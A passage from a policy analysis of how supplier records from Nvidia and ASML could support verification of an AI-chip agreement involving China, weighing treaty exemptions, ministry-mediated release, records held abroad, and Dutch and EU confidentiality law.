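A supplier that collects nothing can also come under suspicion. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a processor designed to stay within American export limits. Washington had agreed two weeks earlier to let Nvidia resume sales to China. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for advanced chips to include tracking functions, and that American experts considered Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" and submit evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

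The regulator published no technical evidence that an H20 could report its location, and it doesn't appear to have published a finding since. Its stated case rested on what American politicians wanted and what Nvidia might be able to do. Beijing also had a commercial motive. It wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and in the following weeks officials discouraged them from buying the H20. But the suspicion wasn't absurd. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of servers containing AI chips.

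ASML has more of this kind of knowledge than Nvidia, because its machines need regular contact with their maker. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable the EUV machines it had sold to TSMC. China has no EUV machines, but a Chinese regulator could reasonably ask whether ASML could also remotely disable the older machines China does have.

In August 2026, Beijing extended the same suspicion to much simpler equipment when it began a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers that run on foreign software, according to Anadolu's *China launches 1st foreign trade national security probe into imported office equipment* (2026).

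China would therefore find supplier records easier to accept than the on-chip security features that Baker and colleagues propose. A chip that reports its location does what the regulator accused the H20 of doing, whereas a delivery log records a sale that the Chinese buyer already knows about.

### A treaty exemption

The agreement could list the records that suppliers may send and protect the people who send them. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress must ratify any treaty that departs from Chinese statutes. It also passes most of those statutes, so an exemption it ratified would have a strong legal position. The State Council could amend Orders 834 and 835 itself. The exemption would have to name the secrecy and espionage laws, because a prosecutor could otherwise argue that it covered only data rules.

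This option would reduce credibility in other states the least, since the records would go straight from the company to the inspectorate. But the engineers would have to believe it. An engineer who was afraid might leave out a suspicious detail, and nobody reading the log could tell. Other governments would therefore trust entries that the machine generates itself, such as counts of wafers exposed, more than entries typed by engineers.

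### A Chinese authority that releases the records

China could instead require the records to pass through one of its own ministries. It accepted a similar arrangement for company audits. For years Chinese secrecy rules kept American regulators from reading the files of firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges. In August 2022 the two sides agreed that American inspectors could choose which audits to inspect and read the complete files. The inspections took place in Hong Kong. By the Chinese account, Chinese regulators supplied the documents and took part in the interviews.

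The American audit board said in December 2022 that it had obtained full access. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had examined, so Chinese involvement had not stopped adverse findings. Two weeks before the deal, though, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, had announced that they would leave the New York exchange. They gave business reasons, but their departure put some of the most sensitive files out of the board's reach. Under an AI agreement, Beijing could likewise move sensitive work out of plants whose records it had agreed to release.

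Other states would also have to consider whether the ministry had changed the data. In the earlier example, a clean report lowered a neutral state's estimate of the chance of a violation from 20 percent to 6 percent. If the state thought the ministry would replace half of all incriminating logs with clean ones, a clean log would lower the estimate only to 14 percent.

The digital fingerprints described earlier would remove most of that doubt, provided ASML sent them to the inspectorate before the ministry saw the pages. China would have to let the fingerprints leave the country, but a fingerprint by itself reveals nothing about a plant.

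A standing approval from the ministry would also be much better than one approval per request, because a plant under suspicion would otherwise learn of the inquiry before the inspectorate had any evidence.

### Records held outside China

Suppliers could limit their reports to data they already hold outside China. In the Netherlands, ASML has its sales contracts, delivery dates, serial numbers and the parts orders that reach its head office. Chinese ministries couldn't filter these records, so other governments would have little reason to suspect Chinese tampering, and China wouldn't have to change its laws before reporting began.

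But the reports would contain much less. In the example of the missing machines, they might have shown that orders for parts had fallen, but not when an engineer last visited. The reports would also become less useful with each year after delivery.

China's Data Security Law extends to activities abroad that harm its national security, and regulators could stop new data from leaving the country. Faegre Drinker expects the list of key sectors under Order 834 to bring new restrictions on cross-border data (*China Doubles Down on Anti-Foreign Sanctions Efforts*, 2026), and Sidley thinks the list is likely to include chips.

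These records would be most useful as a check on the others. An inspectorate could compare the machines listed in a Chinese ministry's file with the serial numbers ASML holds in the Netherlands. China might accept the comparison more readily if the Dutch records also covered American plants.

### Dutch and EU confidentiality rules

Even if the records were kept outside China, ASML wouldn't be free to publish them. Its customers normally require confidentiality by contract, and a service record can reveal how a plant runs its production. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, which the Netherlands put into national law in 2018, permits disclosure that EU or national law requires or allows. A customer could sue ASML for reporting voluntarily, but a Dutch or EU law that required ASML to report would give it a defence.

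Dutch officials have their own duty of secrecy under the General Administrative Law Act, except where a statute requires disclosure. EU data protection law applies to engineers' names in a log and treats a transfer to an international organisation much like one to a foreign country, which is another reason to remove the names.

The Netherlands would therefore have to change its law as well. A legal duty to report would make ASML's reports more credible than voluntary ones, because ASML couldn't choose which customers to report on and an American chipmaker couldn't use its contract to keep its plants out of the reports.
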